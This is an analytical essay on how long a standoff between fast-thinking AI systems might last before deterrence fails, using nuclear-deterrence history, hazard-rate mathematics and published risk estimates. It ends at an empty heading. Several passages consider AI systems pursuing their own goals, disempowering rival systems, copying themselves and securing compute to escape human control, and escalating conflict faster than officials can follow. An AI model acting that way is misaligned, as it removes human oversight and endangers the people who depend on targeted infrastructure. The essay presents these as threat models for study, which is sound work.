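# How long deterrence between fast-thinking AI systems could last before it fails

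## What a standoff between AI systems would be, and what would count as its failure

A standoff is a lasting state in which two rivals could each badly damage the other, but neither attacks for fear of retaliation. For example, two advanced AI systems might each run a large network of data centres, power plants and factories, and each be able to wreck most of the other's network. The standoff ends in deterrence failure when a large-scale attack between the rivals begins, whether one of them chose the attack, launched it by mistake or set it off by accident. The question is how long a standoff could last if the rivals think much faster than people, and so make more decisions and go through more confrontations in a calendar year than governments do.

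No standoff between AI systems exists, so any estimate of how long one would last is a worked example under stated assumptions, not a forecast. The closest precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Many of the basic concepts of deterrence come from American strategists of the late 1950s, who doubted that the weapons alone would keep the peace.

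### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Between armed rivals the expected loss is retaliation, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces able to retaliate after absorbing a full attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) rejected a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would hold off a country with ten thousand missiles. He wrote that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points in very strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million.

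Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force. It must run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without dangerous accidents or false alarms. It must survive the attack, make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy sheltered or dispersed targets. An AI system would face most of these in some form. It could easily copy its software to hidden places, which would help it survive, but the copies would need machines and electricity, which are hard to hide. A cyberweapon held back for retaliation may stop working once the rival repairs the flaw it exploits.

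*Strategic Preemption* and similar models turn this logic into arithmetic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the probability that a first strike destroys the rival's power to retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. If peace counts as zero, a first strike pays only when the prize for winning is worth more than

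$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose D = 100 and I = 1. If a first strike works nine times in ten, the prize must exceed only about 12 to justify it. If it works one time in ten, the prize must exceed 910. Doubling the damage in the nine-in-ten case raises the threshold only to about 23, so protecting forces from a first strike does far more for peace here than adding destructive power. The same paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work) offers no such safety, because the winner would dominate the loser too completely for any second strike. If that is right, no standoff would form, so everything that follows assumes that retaliation remains possible.

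### Crisis stability

The formula treats waiting as safe, but waiting may be the dangerous choice in a crisis, a confrontation in which at least one side seriously considers attacking. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether a small initial chance of attack could multiply as each side comes to fear that the other will attack out of fear, even when both reason well. Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

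One more term puts this into the arithmetic. Let q be the chance that the rival strikes first if one waits, and L the loss from being struck first. The threshold becomes

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D - qL}{\pi}$$

This example keeps D = 100 and I = 1, assumes a first strike works half the time, and sets L at 120, because being struck first is worse than striking and suffering retaliation. When q is 1 per cent, the prize must still exceed about 100 for attacking to look better than waiting. Once q passes 42.5 per cent, the threshold falls below zero, so attacking looks better even with nothing to win. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two rivals who both prefer peace can each reason their way to war.

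As a remedy, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) proposed forces that can wait before launching. If a force must launch within fifteen minutes of a warning and the warning is ambiguous, its owner must risk either starting a war over a false alarm or losing the means to retaliate. A force that can survive a surprise attack removes most of the pressure to launch quickly, and a rival who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty decision.

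### Accident, misreading and miscalculation

An accident is an attack or weapon release that nobody ordered, for example through a malfunction or a test that spreads beyond its limits. In a misreading, one side wrongly believes that an attack has begun and responds to it. A miscalculation is a deliberate move based on a wrong estimate, for example of how much the rival will tolerate or how much of its force would survive.

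These categories overlap. Schelling held that decisions cause wars, and that an accident matters through the decision it triggers. His example was bombers kept in the air with weapons on board. They may well crash more often than bombers on the ground, yet they may make war less likely, because commanders with part of their force safely aloft need not act on doubtful evidence. A sensible way to sort cases is to count a war as accidental only if the event that nobody ordered was itself a large-scale attack. If a small mishap led the other side to think that war had begun, the failure was a misreading. A purely accidental nuclear war is hard to picture, since one stray missile is not a full attack. It is easier to picture such a war between AI systems, because a software fault could launch a whole prepared campaign with no further decision.

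A side may also attack when its estimate is correct. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, because a state that expects its rival to gain the power to dominate everyone has a reason to fight before that happens. Such a war counts as deterrence failure even if nobody made a mistake. Spying, minor sabotage and near misses (events that moved toward war but stopped short of it) do not count. Nor does a peaceful exit, in which the two sides reach a binding agreement or merge, or one side yields.

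### Who the rivals might be

The AI systems might act for states, running warning networks and cyber forces while governments still set the aims. The worry in this case is that governments would lose control of events. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an AGI in charge of strategic deterrence that treats ambiguous signals as threats and escalates faster than people can follow. Officials who would want to stop the exchange might learn of it too late.

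The systems might instead pursue ends of their own. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when more than one such system would survive. In their simplest model, the first system needs time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower any undefended rival. The second system starts later and needs time to prepare its defence. Both survive only if the attack takes longer to prepare than the second system's lag and defence time combined. With an average attack time of 30, a lag of 15 and a defence time of 3, the chance that only one system survives is about 0.3 per cent. With an attack time of 6 and a lag of 60, it is close to certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to be quick relative to both lag and defence, which makes a lone survivor the likelier result. Their model also concerns defence, and a rival that can block an attack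 has less need to deter one. The model therefore supports a standoff between independent AI systems as a possibility, but not as the default outcome.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI outside human control may not respond to threats of retaliation if it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. That argument is about threats made by human institutions. A rival AI of similar strength could threaten the machines and energy that the first needs for almost any goal, so deterrence might still hold between the two. However, how much either would risk for its goals is unknown, and a rival with unfamiliar goals is easy to misjudge.

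### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They start from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals who see this coming would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if need be by striking data centres, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason not to make the bid. This deterrence requires each state to see how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that visible signs such as chips and data centres are poor guides, because a leap can come from better algorithms; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior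 American policymakers in January 2025. A state might therefore attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a real breakthrough, and fear of the other side's errors gives each a motive to strike first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) likewise identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of progress in time to interrupt it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that most projections leave months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. The reply is a fair defence of MAIM against an unrestrained race, but it gives less reason to think that states would judge each other's progress correctly.

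MAIM is about states deterring each other's AI projects, not AI systems deterring each other. It also relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival succeeds, whereas a standoff relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and a very likely response to anyone who crosses it. AI development has no equally clear line, though Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguous threats can also deter.

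MAIM's supporters do not expect it to last indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months, and thinks that whether it then survives for years or decades depends crucially on verification. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry resilient, an alternative closer to the Cold War idea of a secure force.

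### What "fast-thinking" can mean

An AI system may work through a chain of reasoning faster than a person. The speed factor, s, is how many times faster it thinks and decides. If s = 100, the system can do a hundred years' worth of human thinking in one calendar year, and 25 hours' worth during a fifteen-minute warning.

Running more copies of an AI in parallel increases the total work done, but not how fast each copy thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace and runs as 10,000 copies. Together the copies do a million researcher-years of work in a year, but each gets at most a hundred years of consecutive thought. Extra copies help with work that can be divided, such as watching thousands of sensors at once, but help much less when each step depends on the one before.

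Reaction time is the interval between a signal and the response to it. It can be short without any thinking, as with a tripwire, or long for a brilliant system that has to wait for a satellite image or a president's approval. Fast reactions by one side can also shorten the other side's decision time, which is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is still possible. A missile's flight time does not depend on s or on the number of copies. These differences determine how much speed raises the risk per human year.

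All the later calculations assume two rivals. A third would increase the number of hostile pairs from one to three and make it harder to know who had attacked.

### Why the duration matters to people nearby

People would depend on the power grids, networks and factories that the rival systems had made into targets. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think humanity would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If each system has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values, a large population of them will probably include some allies, but a single victor would be an ally only one time in ten. With only two rivals the benefit is modest, because the chance of at least one ally is 19 per cent if their values are independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of persistent conflict between AI systems, and their preference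 for several systems depends on such conflict being rare.

How long the peace lasts also determines what people can do with it. Treaties, inspections, spare power supplies and shelters take months or years to arrange, however quickly the rivals think. At s = 1,000, the rivals do a century's worth of thinking in about five weeks. A peace that was long relative to their thinking speed could therefore end before a parliament had finished debating it. For bystanders, the useful measure is the hazard rate per human year, the chance that deterrence fails in a given year if it has held until then.

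## How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose a standoff has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. Some analysts defend that round figure for nuclear war, but it is only an example here. The standoff has a 99 per cent chance of lasting through its first year. If it does, it has a 99 per cent chance of lasting through the second, so the chance of lasting through both is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. Each further year multiplies the chance by 0.99 again, so it falls to about 90 per cent after ten years and about 50 per cent after 69 years.

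### The survival formula

The hazard may change from year to year, so a general formula has to allow for that. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. In a very short interval dt, a standoff that has lasted until then fails with probability h(t)dt and survives with probability 1 − h(t)dt. The chance of lasting until time T is the product of these survival probabilities over all the intervals up to T. For a small number x, 1 − x is almost equal to e to the power −x, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The product therefore becomes

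$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The integral is the total hazard up to time T, or the area under the hazard curve. The probability that deterrence has failed by time T is 1 − S(T).

If the hazard is constant, the formula reduces to

$$S(T) = e^{-hT}$$

The median duration, the time T at which S(T) = 1/2, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 divided by the hazard rate h.

| Hazard rate per year | Median duration | Failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
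|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 69 years | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 3% | 23 years | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

The chance that deterrence fails at some point depends only on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so a risk of 0.1 per cent a year over 1,000 years gives the same 63 per cent chance of failure as 1 per cent a year over a century. If fast thinking raised the risk per human year tenfold, the median time before failure would fall from 69 years to about seven.

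Over a short period, the total risk is roughly the sum of the yearly risks, so ten years at 1 per cent come to nearly 10 per cent. Over a century, the sum would be 100 per cent, which is too high because a standoff can fail only once, and each later year's risk counts only if the standoff has lasted that long. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman allows for this when he calculates the chance that a child born today, with a life expectancy of 85 years, will live to see a nuclear war. The chance is 25 per cent if the yearly risk is a third of a per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 3 per cent.

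Accidents, misreadings and miscalculations can each end a standoff. If they occur independently, their hazards add, so yearly hazards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 per cent total 1 per cent. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses this rule for hard disks exposed to several kinds of fault, but explicitly treats independence as an assumption, because the data record failures but not their causes. The assumption is even weaker for a standoff, because a tense month makes misreadings and miscalculations more likely at the same time. Adding hazards measured separately in calm periods would therefore underestimate the total.

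### Whether failure is certain in the long run

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The political scientist Joseph Nye recalls this prediction and similar warnings from anti-nuclear campaigners in the 1980s in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Even a 99 per cent chance of war within ten years would have required a hazard rate of about 46 per cent a year, far higher than any moderate estimate of the risk.

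The claim is harder to dismiss when it sets no deadline. Rendall (2022) argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that any event with a non-zero probability over a finite period is almost inevitable given enough time. He rejects the reply that war is different because people can choose to avoid it. Murder is also a choice, he argues, but we can be confident that a city with ten murders a year will have another within the decade unless something changes drastically.

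This argument is correct if the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, but without that condition the conclusion does not follow. If the level is 0.01 per cent a year, the standoff reaches an even chance of failure within about 6,900 years and a 99 per cent chance within about 46,000. Scouras (2019) includes the necessary condition in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, where he writes that even a very low "nondecreasing" yearly likelihood would end in near certainty.

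If the yearly risk of disaster starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the yearly risks (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) never add up to more than 2 per cent. Nye reports a stronger version of the argument, in which disaster is still only a matter of time in this case because the risk never reaches zero. That conclusion is wrong because the total stays small even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

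Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989), in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, worked out the general case from a starting probability and a yearly reduction. If the probability falls by the same proportion every year, the chance that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting value. The reason is that the yearly hazards form a geometric series. With a starting hazard h₀ and a yearly fall of r, they add up to h₀/r, so the eventual probability of failure is approximately

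$$P_\infty = 1 - e^{-h_0/r}$$

If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent each year, the total hazard is 0.5 and the probability of eventual failure is about 39 per cent. If the risk falls by 10 per cent each year instead, that probability is about 10 per cent. Nye quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb, who also started at 1 per cent but assumed a yearly fall of 20 per cent, and got a probability of 5 per cent for all time.

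Suppose the yearly risk of failure starts at 1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, so that it is 0.98 per cent after the first year. Even this small improvement keeps the cumulative probability of failure from ever reaching one half, so the standoff has no median duration. The same is true of any yearly fall greater than about 1.4 per cent. Most of the risk comes early. With a 2 per cent fall, the chance of failure within the first century is about 35 per cent, and all later years add only about four percentage points.

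However, the improvement has to continue. Avenhaus and colleagues also found that if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the probability of eventual failure is 1. This could easily happen if the rivals adopt the simplest safety measures first and find each later one harder. For example, suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 10 per cent in the first year, but each later reduction is 5 per cent smaller than the one before (9.5 per cent in the second year, about 9 per cent in the third). The hazard then levels off at about 0.13 per cent a year, so failure is certain in the long run, and the median time to failure is about 460 years.

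That standoff is still safer for roughly the first three centuries than one whose hazard falls by a steady 2 per cent a year. The chance that it has failed within a hundred years is about 20 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the other. Whether a standoff is certain to fail eventually is therefore a poor guide to which one people should prefer to live with.

A hazard can also approach zero and still make failure certain, if it falls too slowly. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and drops to half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. The total hazard grows ever more slowly but without limit, so the standoff eventually fails. If the total hazard instead stays below a finite limit, the standoff has a non-zero chance of lasting for ever, as Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect*.

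Rendall cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support of inevitability, but their result supports it only when the reductions in yearly risk stop or fade. He also qualifies his most general statement of that position, writing that nuclear war is on the way "barring major change" and accepting that the problem might be solved first or that some other disaster might intervene. The disagreement is over whether rivals can keep lowering the risk for generations. Mathematics cannot settle that question, and the Cold War was too short to settle it. If a standoff might end peacefully, for example through a binding agreement, the calculated probability of eventual failure is an upper limit.

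### When nobody knows the hazard

So far we have treated the hazard as known. But nobody knows even roughly what it is for rivals of a kind that has never existed, and using the best single guess gives the wrong answer over long periods. The right method is to calculate the survival probability for each possible hazard, then average the results, weighted by how likely each hazard is.

Suppose the hazard is constant but unknown, and that beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with a mean m of 1 per cent. Low values are then the most likely, and high ones become steadily less so. Averaging over this distribution gives

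$$S(T) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}e^{-h/m}\,e^{-hT}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+mT}$$

The chance of lasting 1,000 years is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the hazard were known to be exactly 1 per cent, the chance would be about 0.005 per cent. Nearly all of the 9 per cent comes from the possibility that the hazard is much lower than the average. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* attributes the formula that gives 1/11 to Sozou, who derived it for rewards that may be lost before anyone collects them.

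Not knowing the hazard makes little difference at first. The chance of failure within ten years is 9.1 per cent with the unknown hazard and 9.5 per cent with the known one, so not knowing is no reason to worry less about the first decade of a standoff. The median duration is 69 years with the known hazard and 100 years with the unknown one, and the gap becomes large only after that.

The figure of 9 per cent also depends on the shape of the distribution. Ord spreads the probability evenly between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 per cent, which keeps the mean at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 5 per cent. Whether very low hazards are possible matters more. If the hazard were known to be at least 0.2 per cent, with an exponential distribution above that and the same overall mean, the chance would drop to 1.5 per cent. Ord shows that with any such floor, the chance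 of survival eventually declines exponentially, as it does with a known hazard. The long-run prospects therefore depend on how likely one thinks it is that a standoff is almost perfectly safe, and a few decades of experience provide the least evidence about that.

The longer a standoff survives, the more likely it is to have a low hazard, because dangerous standoffs tend to end sooner. Imagine a hundred standoffs, half with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and half with 1.9 per cent, for an average of 1 per cent. After a century, about 45 of the safer half would remain, but only seven or eight of the more dangerous half. A survivor chosen at random would have an 86 per cent chance of being one of the safer ones. The average hazard among the survivors would be about 0.36 per cent, although no standoff had become safer. The hard-disk study describes the same effect in a mixed population of drives,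 where failures seem to become rarer with age because the weaker models fail first.

With the exponential distribution, the expected hazard after T years without failure is m/(1 + mT). If m is 1 per cent, the expected hazard falls to 0.5 per cent after a century and to about 0.09 per cent after a thousand years. This is the slowly falling hazard described earlier, but here the fall comes entirely from learning. Ord stresses that the change is in the observer, and that the thing observed may even be getting more fragile while the estimate of its future improves.

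A few decades of survival rule out high yearly risks much better than they distinguish between low ones. Hellman (2020) points out in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that if the risk of nuclear war were 10 per cent a year, the odds of getting through 60 years would be less than 1 in 500. The chance would be about 55 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 94 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Sixty years without nuclear war are therefore strong evidence against a 10 per cent risk, but they favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by less than two to one. This evidence is weaker if the weapons or the rivals changed during those years, because the calculation assumes a constant risk.

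### Crises that come in clusters

The calculations with a constant hazard also assume that years are independent, like coin tosses, so what happens in one year does not change the risk in the next. Nye objects in The Strategist that human affairs are more like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds of the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been more likely in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. He allows that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-toss model.

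The danger was also very unevenly spread over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, which would make that month nearly 80 times as risky as the average month. He still assumes a constant risk for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

That is reasonable if crises arrive at random. Suppose they come once every 20 years on average, independently of one another, and each has a 20 per cent chance of ending in war. The average hazard is then 1 per cent a year, and the cumulative probabilities are the same as in the table above, even though all the danger falls within a few short episodes. Any decade has a 61 per cent chance of containing no crisis, so we can learn very little from ten quiet years about how dangerous the standoff is.

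The result changes if one crisis tends to bring on others. Suppose the average number of crises stays the same, but they come in clusters of five, with one cluster every hundred years on average. Each cluster has a 67 per cent chance of ending in war, so the hazard is about 0.67 per cent a year and the median duration rises from 69 to 103 years. The standoff lasts longer because it can fail only once. If the second crisis in a cluster leads to war, the remaining three can't cause another failure. But a standoff that has just had one crisis is in much more danger than it is on average over the long run.

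A crisis can also change the risk of war in the next one. If the first crisis carried a 20 per cent risk, and both sides learned enough from each crisis to halve the risk in the next, the chance that any crisis ever led to war would be about 35 per cent. But a crisis may instead leave forces on higher alert and each side more suspicious. If the risk rose from 20 to 30 and then to 40 per cent, the chance of war over the three crises would be 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the risk had stayed at 20. Nye's example of 1963 shows that the risk can fall after a crisis, but one example cannot establish that it usually does.

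Slow-moving measures of danger miss these changes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* resets its Doomsday Clock every few years to indicate how near the world is to catastrophe, and Scouras criticises the clock for failing to reflect short periods of high risk. The Cuban missile crisis happened while the clock was showing a decline in danger, and the attempted coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 happened during the clock's period of least danger. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette in which the world had pulled the trigger once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and was pulling it once a year during the war. If the ordinary risk is 1 per cent a year, two years at fifteen times that level carry about as much risk as thirty ordinary years.

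## Estimates of the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence fails

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a nuclear war since. That record, 77 years long as of 2026, is the only direct evidence of how often nuclear deterrence fails. Every estimate of the yearly risk either relies on it or tries to supplement it with other evidence.

### What the bare record allows

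If the yearly hazard rate is h, the chance of 77 years without war is e to the power −77h. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives

$$h = \frac{\ln 20}{77} \approx 3.9\%$$

If the yearly risk were constant and above about 3.8 per cent, the chance of 77 years without a failure of nuclear deterrence would be less than one in twenty. This makes 3.8 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk. The record sets no lower bound, because a risk of zero would always produce 77 years without a failure. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, gives a similar range, from 0 to 4.4 per cent a year, for a general conventional war between great powers, based on 66 years without one.

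A single best estimate also needs a prior, a view of how likely each level of risk was before anyone looked at the record. If every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely, 77 years without war bring the average down to 1.3 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when nothing else is known, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 0.6 per cent from the same record.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reject the simple frequency of one nuclear war in 72 years, which counts 1945, as an estimate of the yearly risk. Only one country had the bomb in 1945, so there was no nuclear deterrence to fail. The risk also changes with the political situation, and several near misses suggest that it was higher than the frequency implies. Baum and colleagues add that a war that wiped out humanity would leave nobody to count it,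 so people can only observe a history without one. This last effect is small for wars that leave many survivors.

### Hellman's chain of steps

Engineers face a similar problem with machines that have never failed. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so the aircraft seemed perfectly safe. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash that year began with a burst tyre, which ruptured a tank and started a fire. Hellman thinks that analysing these steps beforehand might well have led to the fleet being grounded, and he proposes to study nuclear war in the same way, by examining events that completed some of the steps towards it.

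In 2008 he applied the method to one route, a crisis between the United States and Russia like the one over Cuba in 1962. Baum and colleagues write his model as

$$\lambda = \lambda_{IE} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3$$

Here λ is the yearly rate of full-scale war by this route and λ_IE is the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis. P₁ is the chance that such an event leads to a major crisis, P₂ the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ the chance that this first use grows into full-scale war.

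According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news article about his work, Hellman based the first two numbers on three events: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in about fifty years is a rate of 6 per cent a year, and one of the three led to a major crisis, so P₁ is 33 per cent. He had no past cases to count for P₂ and P₃, so he used a range of 10 to 50 per cent for each.

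Multiplying the first two numbers gives a major crisis about every fifty years. The yearly risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon in such a crisis is 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the risk of full-scale war is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent. If this risk of full-scale war were the only danger, the standoff's median duration would be between about 140 and 3,500 years. The range may be wider, because Hellman's later account puts the lower end of P₂ at 1 per cent.

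Baum and colleagues point out that Hellman should also have given ranges for λ_IE, the yearly rate of starting events, and P₁, the chance that such an event becomes a crisis. With slightly different luck, there could have been no starting events, or five or six. Hellman has since stopped estimating the two parameters separately, because he thinks fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. Separating them added little anyway, since their product is simply one Cuban missile crisis in about half a century.

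### The argument by elimination

Hellman now prefers a shorter argument that estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. He considers 10 per cent a year too high and 0.1 per cent too low, which leaves 1 per cent. Because of the rounding, this means anything from about 0.3 to 3 per cent.

The 66 years without war rule out a yearly risk of 10 per cent. They also make the top of his range, 3 per cent, doubtful, since at that risk a peace that long would happen only about 13 per cent of the time.

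The case against 0.1 per cent is much weaker. Hellman reasons that at this level present policies could continue for about a thousand years before civilisation faced a significant chance of destruction. One major crisis in 66 years suggests about fifteen in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. But a risk of 0.1 per cent a year already implies a 63 per cent chance of war within a thousand years, so his expectation roughly matches that figure and gives no reason to reject it.

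If major crises come once in 66 years and carry all the risk, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year means that each has a 6.6 per cent chance of ending in war. To reject that estimate, Hellman would need to show that the chance is higher. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even, which would make the yearly hazard 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred, which would make it 0.015 per cent. A hazard of 1 per cent a year would require each crisis to have about a two-in-three chance of ending in war, which is higher than even Kennedy's estimate.

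The rest would have to come from accidents and smaller confrontations. Hellman suggests adding smaller confrontations to the model and lists six between 2001 and 2016, including the Georgian war of 2008 and the conflict in Ukraine from 2014. The rate of major crises is very uncertain, because a single crisis in 66 years is compatible with average rates from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

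Hellman has also put the question informally to about 1,000 people over ten years, and the vast majority agreed that a yearly risk of 10 per cent seems too high and 0.1 per cent too low. Many people therefore share his intuition, but they had no more wars to learn from than he did. His stronger defence is that the exact figure matters little for policy, because he considers even 0.1 per cent a year unacceptable.

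### Lundgren's three routes to war

Lundgren used Bayesian statistics, starting with a prior estimate for each unknown quantity and revising it based on what happened. He estimated the chance that a crisis, a mishap that one side mistook for an attack, or a large conventional war would lead to nuclear war in the 66 years after 1945.

For the crisis route, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates to get a prior probability of 21.3 per cent that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. He assumed that war would first have required a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, which would then have had an even chance of leading to war. No such provocation took place, so he lowered the estimate to 11.5 per cent. He treated all the other Cold War crises together as equivalent to one more Cuban missile crisis. Since they also passed without nuclear war, he ended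 with 7.5 per cent for each of the two, or 14.3 per cent together.

The mishap route contributes the most to the total. Lundgren scored each known or presumed mishap by how easily someone could have mistaken it for an attack, with a false missile warning counting five times as much as an ordinary mishap in a crisis. The scores added up to 100 units. He counted one actual mistake, a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, and estimated the chance of a mistake at 1.4 per cent per unit. After allowing for mistakes that would not have led to war, he arrived at a 34.9 per cent chance of nuclear war during the Cold War. Without the 1983 incident, the figure falls to 14.6 per cent. Lundgren acknowledges that the incident can also be read as an officer correctly reporting a false alarm, so a large part of the total depends on how one classifies a single event.

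For conventional war, he started from the frequency of general wars between great powers from 1855 to 1945, which was 2.5 per cent for each year that began in peace. He then used the decades without such a war after 1945 to estimate how much nuclear weapons had reduced that frequency. This route adds a chance of about 19 per cent.

Lundgren put the chance of nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War at 44.3 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year, counting only the crises and mishaps that actually occurred. His main estimate is higher, at 60.9 per cent or 2.1 per cent a year, because it includes conventional war and allows for crises that might have come at worse times. He assumes that from about 1976 both sides were under pressure to launch on warning, before incoming missiles could destroy their forces. In his model, a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would have had a 14.1 per cent chance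 of ending in nuclear war before that change and 36.9 per cent after it, but no Cold War crisis happened in the later period. The risk from mishaps alone over 44 years would have been 70.7 per cent with launch on warning throughout and 18 per cent without it.

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence against Lundgren's result, since a 61 per cent chance of war leaves a 39 per cent chance of none. His inputs are easier to doubt because several are his own judgements, such as an 80 per cent chance of war if certain false warnings had gone uncorrected. When he halved or doubled all ten main inputs, the total fell to 16.4 per cent if every change lowered the risk and rose to 94.7 per cent if every change raised it. Over the Cold War, that is 0.4 to 6.7 per cent a year. All ten inputs are unlikely to err in the same direction, but any one of them could be wrong by more than a factor of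 two.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

A sum over routes to war is too low if it leaves some out. Lundgren omits surprise attacks in peacetime, deranged leaders, and weapons fired by terrorists or without authority. Baum and colleagues tried to include every important route, for all nuclear-armed states, and arrived at fourteen scenarios in two groups. Their basic equation is

$$\lambda_{NW} = \lambda_T P_T + \lambda_F P_F$$

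The first term covers deliberate first strikes. λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke one, and P_T is the chance that a threat does. The second term covers launches by states that wrongly believe they are already under nuclear attack. λ_F is the rate of such false beliefs, and P_F is the chance that one leads to a launch.

The first group contains six scenarios, because a crisis, a direct conventional war or a proxy war can each escalate on purpose or against both sides' wishes. Four others begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident on foreign soil or a terrorist bomb. The last four are false alarms caused by military exercises, harmless events such as research rockets, human error or faulty equipment.

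Tension between the rivals can raise all four quantities in the equation at once. If it doubled each one, the total would be four times as high, which helps explain why a few tense weeks can account for so much of the risk.

Baum and colleagues also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War itself, but they decline to calculate a total probability of nuclear war, which they say would involve considerable guesswork at this stage and would probably be quite mistaken. The incidents give some idea of how often each scenario begins, but estimating the probability of war also requires judging how close each incident came to it. Some specialists argue that many came quite close, while others say that none has since 1945.

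### What experts and forecasters expect

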